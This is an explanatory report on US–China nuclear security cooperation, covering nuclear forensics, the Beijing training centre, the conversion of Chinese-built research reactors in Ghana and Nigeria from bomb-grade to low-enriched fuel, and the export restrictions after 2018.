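When police seize a few grams of uranium, they need to know whose it was, because the thief may have taken only a sample. Investigators try to find out by analysing the material itself, which is called nuclear forensics. Uranium with 4 percent uranium-235 was probably meant for a power reactor, while a much higher share suggests a research reactor or a weapons programme. Uranium-236, which hardly exists in nature, shows that the uranium has been inside a reactor. Impurities and the size and shape of a pellet can point to a particular factory.

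The centre's analysts can measure nuclear material without damaging it. One machine scans waste drums for gamma rays from many angles to find uranium or plutonium inside. For more precise results, the analysts dissolve a small sample and put it through a mass spectrometer, which gives the atoms an electric charge, sorts them by weight and counts each kind. They analyse the smallest traces in a clean room, because a speck of dust from another sample could spoil the result.

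In the summer of 2017 the IAEA tested this skill in a round robin, sending identical uranium oxide pellets to the centre and 30 other laboratories around the world. Because the pellets were the same, any difference in the results had to come from the laboratories. If one factory makes fuel at 4.0 percent and another at 4.1 percent, an error of a tenth of a percentage point could send the police to the wrong factory.

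The Beijing team did best on at least one measurement, which is impressive for a laboratory in its second year, although the public account does not give its other results. The test covered only part of the work of identifying a pellet's source. Analysts also have to compare their measurements with records of what each factory has made, and governments and companies are reluctant to share those records.

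Laboratories check their instruments with reference materials, which are samples whose composition is known precisely. If a sample is known to contain 93.0 percent plutonium-239 and the instrument reads 93.4, the analyst knows how much to correct. NNSA gave the centre certified reference materials, and the Energy Department obtained an exception to US law so that it could ship plutonium to Beijing for this purpose.

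Xu Zhenhua, a deputy head of the centre's operator, told Stone, "You would not expect that," and added that the amount was very small. China already had tonnes of military plutonium, so a tiny sample could not help it build weapons. The obstacle was legal and political, and American officials evidently cared enough about the laboratory to overcome it.

### Courses on cyberattacks

The best-documented joint teaching at the centre was on computer security. In the autumn of 2016, instructors from American national laboratories gave a five-day introductory course that was 80 percent lectures, according to *Developing a multi-year nuclear-cyber capability development training and education program*. The paper is by Zong, Liu and colleagues, who come from the centre's operator and from Idaho National Laboratory, a fifth American laboratory that joined the work later.

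A second course, on managing cyber risk, ran for eight days in June 2018. The version taught in July 2019 was 70 percent group exercises and used the mock plant. Students worked through one scenario over the week, identifying the most important computers, looking for flaws in hardware and software, and responding to an attack. At least one version of the course also taught how intruders defeat motion detectors.

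The instructors had little official guidance to teach from. Chinese nuclear sites had to have cybersecurity plans, as sites in other industries did, but China had no specific nuclear rules on what protections to include. The two teams therefore adapted American practice for the courses. They also spent a lot of time with their interpreters making sure that both sides meant the same thing by the same word. Anyone planning talks on AI should probably expect to do the same.

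These courses continued after official cooperation began to decline. In 2019 the teams planned another course for December and were drawing up a timetable for the next five years. It is unclear how much of that timetable they carried out.

### How many people train there

At the opening, CAEA's director Xu Dazhe said the centre could train about 2,000 people a year. Chen and Liu, writing in about September 2019, counted 150 courses and workshops since 2016, with more than 3,500 participants, 30 percent of them foreign. Over the three and a half years since the opening, that averages about 1,000 people a year, or half the stated capacity.

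The average may be even lower, at under 450 a year, because elsewhere Chen and Liu give the same total for the whole period since China founded the center's operator in 2011. But 2016 is the more likely starting date, since Gaspar, in *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre supports international training efforts*, also counts from the center's opening that year. His figures, published by the IAEA in early 2020, are slightly lower, at just over 3,000 people, 800 of them from abroad. Such totals may also count people twice if they took two courses.

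The average course had about 23 participants. At that size, the centre would need to run 86 courses a year to train 2,000 people, and it was running about 43. A new institution needs time to write courses and hire teachers, so the shortfall does not reflect very badly on it. The figures also stop before the pandemic, and it is unclear how busy the centre has been since.

Most of the trainees were Chinese and came from power stations, other nuclear sites and law enforcement agencies. Foreign trainees came largely from the Asia-Pacific region. The centre offered 26 courses. Managers of nuclear sites, design institutes, customs officials and front-line officers helped to prepare the teaching materials. American and Chinese experts still meet at the centre, most recently in July 2026, but as unofficial participants in a dialogue.

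### The role of the IAEA

China's centre belongs to an international network of such training centres, which IAEA member states set up in February 2012 to share courses and experience. The IAEA coordinates the network but does not own or run the Beijing centre, which hosted the network's annual meeting in 2019. That year the IAEA's own nuclear security courses reached just over 2,000 people worldwide, roughly as many as the Beijing centre alone was supposed to be able to train.

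In September 2019 the IAEA also made the centre's operator a Collaborating Centre, a status for national institutions that do research and training with the agency. The agreement covers radiation detectors and physical protection systems, including tests in harsh conditions, which suit the environmental laboratory well.

China also has a commercial interest in this work, because a connection to the IAEA should help it sell more security devices. China Daily's *First IAEA nuclear security cooperation center established in China* (2019) mentions that Chinese devices are already used in aviation and on railways in China and have been exported to Tanzania and Uganda.

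The IAEA has since built its own training centre, which began with 23 courses, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA unveils nuclear security training centre*. Countries that want training without Chinese or American sponsorship can now go there instead. The Beijing centre still benefits from its link with the agency, which gives China a reason independent of Washington to keep foreign courses going.

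### Whether Chinese sites became safer

There is very little public evidence that the training made Chinese nuclear sites more secure. It probably did some good, since practising against a live opponent should make guards better at their job. But the published figures count courses and participants, the same weakness that GAO found in NNSA's figures for the ports, and the round robin measures only the skill of the centre's analysts.

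Zhang expected that exercises at the centre would train guards but would not show how well security worked at operating sites. A team that performs well in a mock building may still have too few people on the night shift or an unrepaired camera at its own site. In the United States, mock attacks at real sites have often revealed problems that inspections of individual parts of the security system had missed.

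He also gives an example of a problem that such tests would need to catch. A Chinese regulator told him in 2012 that guards at some enrichment plants had switched off the exit detectors to make them last longer. Even if a course teaches guards why they should leave the detectors on, only an unannounced visit can show whether they do.

The centre's operator could find out by comparing sites that had sent many people for training with sites that had sent few, because it also carries out security inspections and evaluates protection systems at nuclear sites. The IAEA describes analysing a country's needs and evaluating the results as the foundation of a good training centre. If the operator has made such a comparison, it has not published it, although a summary that named no sites would not help a thief.

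### The absent weapons laboratory

Scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics had still not taken part in the centre's work by August 2017. China had proposed more joint work there that spring, on radioactive materials and other subjects. Page Stoutland of NTI said "the potential is there" for the academy to join.

The centre still had some connection to the military sector despite the academy's absence. Its operator belongs to the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, the agency that oversees China's defence industry. Staff who learned a better way to protect a vault could pass it on to weapons sites through that agency. American specialists could not know whether this had happened, and could not help adapt the method to a site they had never seen.

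## Replacing bomb-grade fuel in Chinese-built research reactors

The joint work on research reactors had a clearer security benefit than training courses, whose effect on the safety of nuclear sites is hard to judge. An aircraft flew a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium out of Ghana, so nobody could steal it there anymore. American and Chinese engineers first had to design a new core for the Miniature Neutron Source Reactor (MNSR), so that Ghana could give up its highly enriched uranium (HEU) and still have a working reactor.

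### The reactor and where China built it

The MNSR supplies neutrons, mostly to find out what materials are made of. In a technique called neutron activation analysis, a researcher puts a sample of rock or soil beside the core, and some of the sample's atoms absorb neutrons and become radioactive. The gamma rays these atoms give off show which elements the sample contains and how much of each. The technique can help to value a mineral deposit or trace pollution, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne, NNSA collaborate with China to convert micro-reactor*. Universities and hospitals can also use the reactor to train staff and make short-lived isotopes.

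The reactor gives off 30 kilowatts of heat, about as much as fifteen electric kettles. It needs no pumps, because warm water rises from the core and cooler water takes its place. The core is slightly larger than a gallon paint can and has 350 places for thin pins. Most of the pins contain fuel, and the rest are dummies. A single control rod, which absorbs neutrons, starts and stops the chain reaction.

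One of these reactors can run on about 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Water slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235, and a beryllium reflector around the core sends escaping neutrons back in. A bare sphere of uranium at that enrichment, with no water or reflector, would need to weigh about 56 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, *The Final Stretch*, 2021). A bomb could not work with 1 kilogram in the same way, because slowed neutrons multiply too slowly and the device would blow itself apart before much of the uranium split.

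The China Institute of Atomic Energy built nine of these reactors from the mid-1980s, modelling them on Canadian and American designs.

| Reactor | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Beijing (the prototype) | Low-enriched uranium (LEU) since March 2016 |
| Shanghai | Shut down |
| Shandong | Shut down |
| Shenzhen | HEU in 2021; unclear since |
| Near Islamabad, Pakistan (1989) | HEU in 2021; unclear since |
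| Isfahan, Iran (1994) | HEU; escaped the strikes of June 2025, condition after those of 2026 unclear |
| Accra, Ghana (1995) | LEU since July 2017 |
| Near Damascus, Syria (1996) | HEU; talks on conversion in June 2026 |
| Zaria, Nigeria (2004) | LEU since November 2018 |

### Fitting weaker fuel into the same space

The old core in Ghana held about 1.1 kilograms of uranium, of which 1 kilogram was uranium-235. The same weight of uranium enriched to 13 percent would have contained only about 140 grams of uranium-235, far too little to sustain a chain reaction. Engineers could add more uranium, but most of it would be uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and seldom splits. The new core therefore needed more uranium-235 than the old one, and it had to fit inside the existing reflector.

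The designers solved the problem by replacing the uranium-aluminium compound in the old fuel pins with uranium dioxide, the ceramic fuel used in ordinary power stations. Uranium dioxide holds much more uranium in the same space. The designers also chose structural materials that absorb fewer neutrons.

The table compares the old Ghanaian core with two versions of the new one. The enrichment, pin numbers and reactivity come from *Conversion of the Ghana's Miniature Neutron Source Reactor from HEU to LEU* (2017), by the Ghanaian operators and regulators Odoi, Gbadago and colleagues. The weights in the first two columns come from Miles Pomper, a nonproliferation specialist who wrote about the project for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The weights in the last column are estimates that assume each pin held as much uranium as in the first LEU design.

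| | Old HEU core | First LEU design | Core tested in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 90.2% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Fuel pins | 344 | 348 | 334 |
| Total uranium | 1.1 kg | 10.9 kg | about 10.4 kg |
| Uranium-235 | 1.00 kg | 1.36 kg | about 1.36 kg |
| Excess reactivity | 4.00 mk | 3.76 mk | 4.00 mk |

Excess reactivity is the margin by which the chain reaction would grow if operators fully withdrew the control rod. At 4 mk (thousandths), each generation of neutrons would be about 0.4 percent larger than the one before. A reactor needs some margin because the reaction weakens as the water warms and as neutron-absorbing waste products build up in the fuel. But too much is dangerous. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge late, up to a minute or so after the atom splits. If the margin is smaller than that, as the MNSR's is, the reaction cannot grow without the late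 neutrons, so it grows slowly enough to control.

The first LEU design, with fuel enriched to 12.5 percent, filled 348 of the 350 places for fuel pins and still fell short of 4 mk, so the engineers raised the enrichment to 13 percent. They calculated that 339 pins would then give 4.32 mk. When the Chinese institute assembled a real core, 334 pins gave 4.00 mk, the same as the old core. The prototype in Beijing had kept the 12.5 percent fuel.

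The new core delivers fewer neutrons to samples than the old one at the same power, even when their reactivity matches. Both cores split about the same number of atoms each second, so they release about the same number of neutrons, but the uranium-238 in the new core absorbs more of them before they reach the sample. Odoi and colleagues report that running the new core at 10 percent more power, or 33 kilowatts, would restore the old neutron flux (the number of neutrons passing through a given area each second), and that the reactor could do this safely.

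These results come from calculations and the test in Beijing, not from the finished reactor. After the conversion, the International Atomic Energy Agency stated in *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation* that Ghana had kept all its research capabilities. The reactors in Beijing and Zaria also reached full capacity on the new fuel. That is good evidence that the design works, though a better test would compare the flux at the same sample position before and after conversion. When Ghana's reactor restarted, Benjamin Nyarko, the head of the country's atomic energy commission, said the reactor's physicists would now find out how the two fuels compared.

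### The bargain over a test facility

The IAEA began studying the problem in 2006 with all the countries that operated MNSRs. Until then, the United States had concentrated on research reactors that it or the Soviet Union had supplied, because they used much more HEU. In 2009, at an industry meeting in Beijing, American and Chinese representatives agreed to deal with the Chinese-built ones as well.

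They worked out the terms over the following year. The United States would pay $1.7 million and build a zero-power test facility in China, and China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied. Argonne and the China Institute of Atomic Energy signed the agreement in Beijing on 17 September 2010, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne, China sign agreement to develop Zero Power Test Facility* (2010). The agreement also covered manufacturing the first LEU core.

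A zero-power facility sustains a chain reaction at such low power that the fuel barely warms up and does not become dangerously radioactive. Staff can therefore add or remove pins until the core behaves as it should. No two MNSRs were quite alike, and small differences in the pins or the reflector could change the reactivity by more than a calculation could reliably predict. Testing at the facility allowed staff to find errors in Beijing rather than in Accra. John Stevens, an Argonne engineer, told Richard Stone for the article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site that he considered the facility the most unusual technical feature of the project.

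The deal suited both governments. The Americans paid once for equipment that could serve every MNSR. This cost less than a tenth of what the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent on radiation detection in Shanghai. China kept control of its reactor design and of the guarded building on the institute's campus where the tests took place.

### From Beijing to Accra

The two sides converted the prototype first. Chinese staff unloaded its HEU in 2015 and put it in a shipping container that Argonne had designed. They loaded the new core in March 2016, and the reactor reached full capacity on 26 March, a few days before the last Nuclear Security Summit. This was the first time China had converted a reactor with foreign partners.

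Ghana had asked the IAEA for help in 2014. Ghanaian staff replaced the crane in the reactor hall, built a concrete platform outside and resurfaced the access roads so that the site could handle heavy shielded containers called casks. They began removing the old core on 19 August 2016 and took ten days, most of which they spent practising. Sosny, a Russian company that had designed the transfer cask, trained the team on a mock-up and certified them to operate the cask.

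On the eighth day, IAEA inspectors broke the seal on the reactor. The team would have to take out the control rod to reach the core, so Chinese specialists first inserted cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to prevent a chain reaction. On the ninth day the team removed the rod and lowered underwater cameras. On the tenth they drew the core up into the cask, let the water drain for an hour, closed the bottom and lifted the cask out with the new crane.

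The cask spent 49 days at a radioactive waste centre on the commission's grounds, with police and soldiers on guard. In October, Sosny and ÚJV, a Czech nuclear research company, helped transfer the core to a stronger cask made by Škoda, a Czech manufacturer. They dried the new cask under vacuum for about twenty hours, checked it for leaks and put it inside an outer container for the flight.

The HEU stayed in Ghana until August 2017, almost a year after it had left the reactor. When Stone visited that summer, it was in a three-metre cask under a black tarpaulin outside the reactor hall, beside a soldier with an automatic weapon. This stage carried some risk of theft because the uranium was already packed for transport, but a thief would have needed a crane, a lorry and a way past the soldiers.

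The new core arrived in 2017, and Li Yiguo of the China Institute of Atomic Energy led the start-up. After a colleague pulled out the last of three packets of cadmium, Li had the control rod raised two centimetres at a time. After each step, the neutron count jumped and then levelled off, because the chains of fission were still dying out. If each generation of neutrons is 90 percent as large as the last, one starting neutron leads to ten in all (1 ÷ 0.1). At 99 percent, it leads to a hundred. When each generation is as large as the last, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical.

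The reactor reached that point without incident, to the relief of Peter Hanlon, who led the American delegation. The conversion was completed on 13 July, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Research reactor in Ghana converted to LEU*. The old core left Accra under armed escort and reached Beijing by air on 26 August. Ghana's physicists could then resume their experiments, including work for several dissertations that had been on hold for a year.

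The work in Ghana involved many more organisations than the two that had designed the fuel:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Designing the new core | Argonne and the China Institute of Atomic Energy |
| Licensing the casks and overseeing the work | Ghana's Nuclear Regulatory Authority |
| Removing the old core | Ghanaian staff, with help from Sosny, the Chinese institute, Idaho National Laboratory and the IAEA |
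| Packing it for the flight | Sosny and ÚJV |
| Checking and sealing the casks | IAEA inspectors |
| Guarding the material in Ghana | Ghanaian police and soldiers |
| Starting the new core | The China Institute of Atomic Energy |
| Storing the returned HEU | China |

It is less clear who paid. The new core cost $1.5 million. Under the 2010 bargain, China was supposed to pay for the conversion, but Odoi and colleagues list the US Department of Energy, the IAEA and China as joint sponsors, without giving each one's share. China may therefore have paid less than it first agreed to.

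### Nigeria

Nigeria's reactor is at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria, in the north, where armed violence made the HEU a greater worry than it had been in Accra. Nigerian operators and regulators had watched the removal in Ghana. By then the Ghanaians had turned their mock-up into a full-scale training centre where operators from other countries could practise removing a core.

The new core in Zaria went critical on 2 November 2018, and the reactor reached full capacity later that month. About 1 kilogram of HEU returned to China at the end of the year. Norway and Britain supported the project along with the United States, China and the IAEA, so the cost was spread even more widely than in Ghana. The Nigerian reactor was the last of the 11 operating research reactors in Africa to use HEU, according to *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* (Nunez, 2020).

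American and Chinese teams finished replacing the reactor's bomb-grade fuel in the same year that the United States tightened its nuclear export rules for China and official cooperation began to shrink. The reactor's location in a third country may have helped, because neither government had to open a sensitive site to the other.

### How much one kilogram matters

One MNSR core holds about 1 kilogram of HEU, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. A group would need to steal about 25 cores to get that much, but China built only nine. Pomper and colleagues cite a Los Alamos calculation that a thick shell of natural uranium would reduce the amount needed for a chain reaction to about 20 kilograms, which is still around 20 cores.

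The gain also looks small beside other work. By March 2021, NNSA had counted more than 6,800 kilograms of HEU removed from civilian use or diluted to LEU worldwide. Ghana and Nigeria contributed about 2 kilograms. One study put South Africa's stock at 700 to 750 kilograms in 2014, and in 2007 two groups of armed intruders had spent nearly an hour inside the perimeter of Pelindaba, where South Africa keeps it. President Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma asking him to give up HEU, but Zuma refused. If the aim was to keep terrorists from getting a bomb's worth of material in Africa, the two conversions left almost all of the problem unsolved.

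Supporters of the conversions reply that the quantity at a site is only part of the risk. Pomper notes that research reactors are often on university campuses with little security, and some are in countries especially exposed to terrorism. A thief usually steals from the easiest place, and a group might collect material from several places. These are good reasons to clear weakly guarded sites, but whoever stole one core would still have to find more than 20 kilograms elsewhere.

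The HEU fuel in a used core can lose most of its radioactivity within months of leaving the reactor, after which a thief could handle it without being incapacitated. The reactor also uses up little of its uranium. Even running at full power day and night, an MNSR would split only about 12 grams of uranium-235 a year, or about 1 percent of its core. The fuel returned from Africa was therefore still about 90 percent enriched after years of use.

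Removing the last HEU from Ghana and Nigeria also means that neither country has to guard any, and if police there seize some, they will know it came from abroad. The benefit lasts because a core returned to China leaves no copy behind, whereas an AI model might. The returned uranium added negligibly to China's military stock.

The conversions also set a limited precedent. Engineers can learn how to change a core from a demonstration, but their government decides whether to do it. The Nigerians who watched the work in Ghana had their own new core within about two years. Pakistani researchers also observed the Ghana conversion, but Pakistan was still using HEU four years later.

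Replacing the fuel reduced the world's supply of bomb material only modestly, and calling it a major blow to nuclear terrorism would be an exaggeration. It was still worth doing because it removed a small but real target for terrorists, a new core cost about $1.5 million, and the host country kept its reactor.

### Why four reactors still had the old fuel in 2020

By June 2020 the technical problem was largely solved, and officials were discussing which of the remaining four reactors to convert next. China had signed an agreement to take back Syria's fuel and had told the IAEA that it was ready to take Iran's and Pakistan's. The obstacles that remained differed by reactor.

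Iran had attended all the technical meetings, but it was unclear whether the country had a plan to convert its reactor. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, did not cover the reactor. The negotiators apparently didn't think it was a priority, understandably, since they were trying to restrict a far larger enrichment programme. Pomper and colleagues suggested that the United States could pay for a conversion while China did the technical work, which would keep American specialists out of Iranian sites.

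Pakistan supported in principle reducing the use of HEU, but cited economic, technical and political constraints. Foreign donors were apparently willing to help, so money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Some of the people Pomper and colleagues consulted said the delay was mainly because Pakistan had not sent the IAEA a letter committing itself to the project. Pakistan also did not join the 22 countries that pledged at the 2016 summit to convert or close their civilian HEU reactors as soon as they could.

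In Syria, the civil war that began in 2011 prevented the work. China had agreed before the war to take the fuel. Syria later asked the IAEA for help, twice according to one account, but no donor had publicly committed money by 2021.

The Shenzhen reactor's continued use of bomb-grade fuel is the hardest to excuse. The reactor is at a university in one of China's richest cities, far from any war, and China needed nobody's permission to convert it. Its operators blamed a lack of funds, but a new core cost only a small fraction of what the Chinese government had paid towards the training centre in Beijing. It seems more likely that no ministry thought one university reactor important enough to pay for. China could also have shut it down, as it had the reactors in Shanghai and Shandong.

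### What has happened since

The reactors in Pakistan and Shenzhen were still listed as unconverted in August 2021. It is unclear whether either has changed its fuel since then.

Iran's MNSR is at Isfahan, a large nuclear site that was among the targets when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* reported damage to several buildings there, including a uranium conversion plant and a fuel factory. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, lists the MNSR among 13 facilities that the attacks had not affected. Iran had let inspectors into all of these at least once since the bombing, except a power station in the early stages of construction.

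American bombs struck Tehran within hours of that report's release, according to Scientific American. The reactor may well have survived these strikes too, but the February inspection record predates them and so cannot establish that. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in September 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed the year before.

The political effect of the strikes is easier to judge than the physical one. To convert the reactor, Iran would have to let foreign specialists remove nuclear material, probably with money from a government that had just bombed it. Iran also had far more enriched uranium elsewhere. Before the first attacks, it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, containing up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA no longer knows how much of that stock remains or where it is. Negotiators are unlikely to spend much effort on the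 MNSR, which contains 1 kilogram of uranium-235.

Syria is now the country most likely to convert its reactor next. The reactor has stayed under IAEA safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International notes, but a wider dispute between Syria and the agency hindered normal cooperation. In 2011 the IAEA's governing board found that Syria had broken its safeguards obligations by failing to declare another reactor, which was under construction when it was destroyed in 2007. Syria's new openness about that project allowed the board to close the case on 9 September 2026, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026).

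Talks on the MNSR had started before then. In early June, a Syrian delegation spent a week at the IAEA in Vienna discussing a new core with American, Canadian and other technical teams. *Syria discusses low-enriched fuel for MNSR reactor at IAEA talks in Vienna* (Alzuhairi, 2026) names the United States and Canada but not China. Chinese specialists may have been on the other teams, and it would be odd to plan the conversion without the institute that built the reactor. If they were absent, the United States has continued its side of the work without China, its original partner.

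Later that month, rumours spread online that foreigners would take the reactor away. The Syrian Atomic Energy Commission denied this and promised that Syria would keep the reactor and all its equipment, as Dhawa (2026) reported in *Syrian Atomic Energy Commission denies reports on transfer of research reactor*. The commission described the change of fuel as a routine technical measure under IAEA supervision. It gave no date, saying only that the change would happen once the present fuel reached the end of its life. Because the reactor uses so little uranium, its owners could delay the change for a long time.

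## The decline of official cooperation after 2018

US and Chinese officials finished some nuclear security programmes, started few new ones and stopped holding their annual meeting, but neither government ever announced an end to the cooperation. In October 2018 the US government announced strict limits on selling nuclear technology to China, but those limits concerned trade, and some joint security work continued after them.

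### The annual dialogue, 2016 to 2018

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in 2015, he and Barack Obama announced that their officials would meet every year to discuss nuclear security. The first round ended in Stockholm on 20 February 2016. About six weeks later, at the last Nuclear Security Summit, the two governments said they planned to keep meeting annually, according to China Daily's *Leaders say working together on security crucial for stability* (2016).

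The United States and China held further rounds of their nuclear security dialogue in 2017 and 2018. Robert Gromoll of the State Department and Dong Zhihua of China's foreign ministry led the second round in Washington on 23 May 2017. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) reported that the two sides agreed, in general terms, to coordinate more closely at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Dong and Eliot Kang of the State Department led the third round in Beijing on 17 April 2018. The ministry reported in *The Third China-United States Nuclear Security Dialogue* (2018) that the two sides made more specific promises this time. They agreed to do more to convert Miniature Neutron Source Reactors (MNSRs), secure radioactive sources and detect radiation, and to make full use of the Beijing centre.

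The dialogue did not seem to be failing in April 2018, although fewer American agencies took part. The Pentagon, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had sent people to the Washington meeting, but none of them is on the Chinese ministry's list for the Beijing meeting, perhaps only because Beijing was further away.

There is no public record of a fourth round of the dialogue. If the two countries had kept alternating as hosts, the United States would have hosted it in 2019. This weakly suggests that the Americans let the dialogue lapse, but China could also have declined an invitation.

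The joint projects stopped at different times:

| Work | Last known official activity | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation screening at Yangshan | Handover to Chinese customs, around the end of 2014 | Finished as planned |
| Annual dialogue | April 2018 | No public explanation |
| Converting Chinese-built reactors | Nigeria, late 2018 | No agreed plan for the remaining reactors |
| Joint courses at the Beijing centre | July 2019 | Unclear; the teams had planned another for December |

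Much of the decline therefore consisted of projects ending with nothing to replace them.

One official channel may still exist: the joint committee set up under the 1990s agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and China's National Energy Administration use it to oversee technical cooperation. The committee meets every year and covers protection against theft and sabotage, among other subjects, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *US, China Hold Joint Meeting to Discuss Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Technology*. It is unclear when the committee last met.

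### The export policy of October 2018

The US Department of Energy announced the new export policy on 11 October 2018, after a review led by the National Security Council. NNSA, which ran the security programmes, took part in the review and so helped to restrict the trade.

The stated reason was to stop China from diverting American civil nuclear technology to military or other unauthorised uses. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China’s Illegal Diversion of U.S. Civil Nuclear* (2018), energy secretary Rick Perry said the United States could not ignore China's efforts to obtain technology "outside of established processes". The department also wanted to weigh these risks against the immediate effect on American nuclear companies.

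The policy was partly a relief for those companies because officials could now start clearing the backlog of their applications to export to China. The applications had been on hold since 2017 while the review went on, according to *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China* by NEI, the industry's trade association.

The policy set defaults for officials deciding on licences. Under a presumption of approval, they would normally grant a licence if checks on the buyer found nothing worrying, and under a presumption of denial, they would normally refuse. The table summarises the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*.

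| Export | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Extending licences for technology transferred before 2018, except for small or advanced reactors; new technology for operating reactors safely; technology needed to support the sale of commercially available items | Most other new technology; anything related to small light-water reactors or to advanced reactors of other types |
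| Equipment | Parts for the AP1000 and its Chinese version; some small or advanced reactors, if China learns only how to install and run them | Parts for China's competing Hualong One; American parts unique to the larger CAP1400 |
| Nuclear material | Most requests | None, apart from the company below |
| Anything for China General Nuclear | None | All requests |

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. China was building several reactors of one such design, the AP1000 from the American company Westinghouse, under a 2007 technology transfer agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018). The 2018 US export policy protected that business. It also directed officials to refuse exports of equipment that would help China in "direct economic competition with the United States",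 so it served commercial purposes as well as military ones.

The export policy did not mention training guards, detecting smuggled material or removing highly enriched uranium (HEU) from research reactors. The reactor conversion in Nigeria and the courses at the Beijing centre continued after the policy took effect, so it alone cannot have ended the security work.

The policy may have made that work more difficult, though. On the day of the announcement, the Energy Department sent it to the officials who oversee its laboratories, including the site manager for Argonne, which had designed the new reactor cores (distribution list in U.S. Department of Energy, *PF 2019-03 U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, 2018). An engineer who wanted to send a calculation to a Chinese colleague now had a good reason to ask a lawyer first. There is no public evidence that the policy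 blocked a particular security project.

### China General Nuclear and TerraPower

China General Nuclear (CGN) is a state-owned company that builds and operates power stations. In April 2016 the US Justice Department indicted CGN and a senior employee for conspiring to develop special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the United States without the Energy Department's permission. According to Law360, the indictment alleged that the employee had recruited American experts to advise CGN on small reactors, fuel assemblies, detectors inside the reactor core and testing reactor software.

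The Energy Department later described this as a conspiracy "to steal U.S. nuclear technology". The actual charge was the narrower one of getting help without a licence. Unlicensed advice can help a company as much as stolen plans, but American laboratories were advising other Chinese nuclear institutions at the same time with their government's approval.

Washington indicted a Chinese nuclear company within weeks of the opening of the Beijing centre. The official dialogue met twice more after the indictment, so for two years Washington worked with Chinese nuclear officials while prosecuting the company.

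Under the 2018 policy, the restrictions on CGN would last until the US government was satisfied with how the company had dealt with the indictment. Washington instead tightened them in August 2019, when it put CGN on a trade blacklist for allegedly trying to obtain advanced American technology for military use, according to Reuters' *US suspends shipping of nuclear materials to China's CGN*.

The policy also ended a project that had been legal. In 2015 TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, agreed with China National Nuclear Corporation to build its first travelling wave reactor in China. The reactor was designed to turn uranium-238 into plutonium and then burn that plutonium as fuel. Because it was an advanced reactor that did not use light water, its technology fell into the category that officials were now supposed to refuse. Pan writes that the restrictions ended this partnership and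 others like it.

TerraPower lost a customer and a building site. China's protection against nuclear theft did not change.

### Later export restrictions

Washington tightened the export rules several more times. In September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended the general licence that let companies send radioactive material and deuterium to CGN without applying for each export. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is used in some reactors and in boosted nuclear weapons, which use fusion to make the fission explosion more powerful. The regulator acted out of concern about China's growing weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021).

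In August 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) extended the rule to all of China, requiring a specific licence to export uranium, plutonium or deuterium there for nuclear use. At the same time, the Commerce Department introduced licence rules for generators and other power-station equipment (Export Compliance Daily, *US Tightens China-Related Nuclear Export Controls*, 2023).

By 2025 nuclear equipment had become part of the general trade dispute. The Commerce Department suspended licenses to export it to China as the two countries fought over tariffs, according to four people familiar with the suspension cited in Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025). A Chinese researcher quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) thought the suspension would do little harm. He said that American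 restrictions on computer chips "have real teeth" but those on nuclear equipment do not, because China had learned to make most of the parts. If he was right, the restrictions cost American companies sales without slowing China much.

### Legal limits on the security work itself

Congress put conditions on some nuclear security cooperation with China in December 2016, well before the decline. The law covers the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helps other countries secure dangerous weapons and material. Under *50 U.S.C. § 3735*, the Pentagon has to commit the programme's money for China in half-yearly instalments and report to Congress at least 15 days before each one.

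The reports must cover whether China has tried to arrest Li Fangwei, whom American prosecutors charged in 2014, and to disrupt his trade in weapons technology. They must also cover whether China has supplied other countries with missile parts. The law does not cut off funding if the findings are unfavorable, but an official who wants to buy a radiation detector for China must first report to Congress on Li, which gives opponents of the cooperation two chances a year to object.

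The final text of the December 2024 defence bill added another restriction, barring Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia starting in April 2025. Ambrose (2024), in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, notes that the energy secretary could make exceptions and that the ban did not cover people involved in certain nonproliferation or counterterrorism work. A Chinese specialist learning to analyse seized uranium might therefore still be admitted, but only if American officials were willing to defend the visit.

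In March 2025, Congress also moved $185 million from NNSA's nonproliferation budget to nuclear weapons, according to *Congress Cuts NNSA Nonproliferation Budget* (Liang, 2025). The cut affected work around the world, but little official work with China remained by then.

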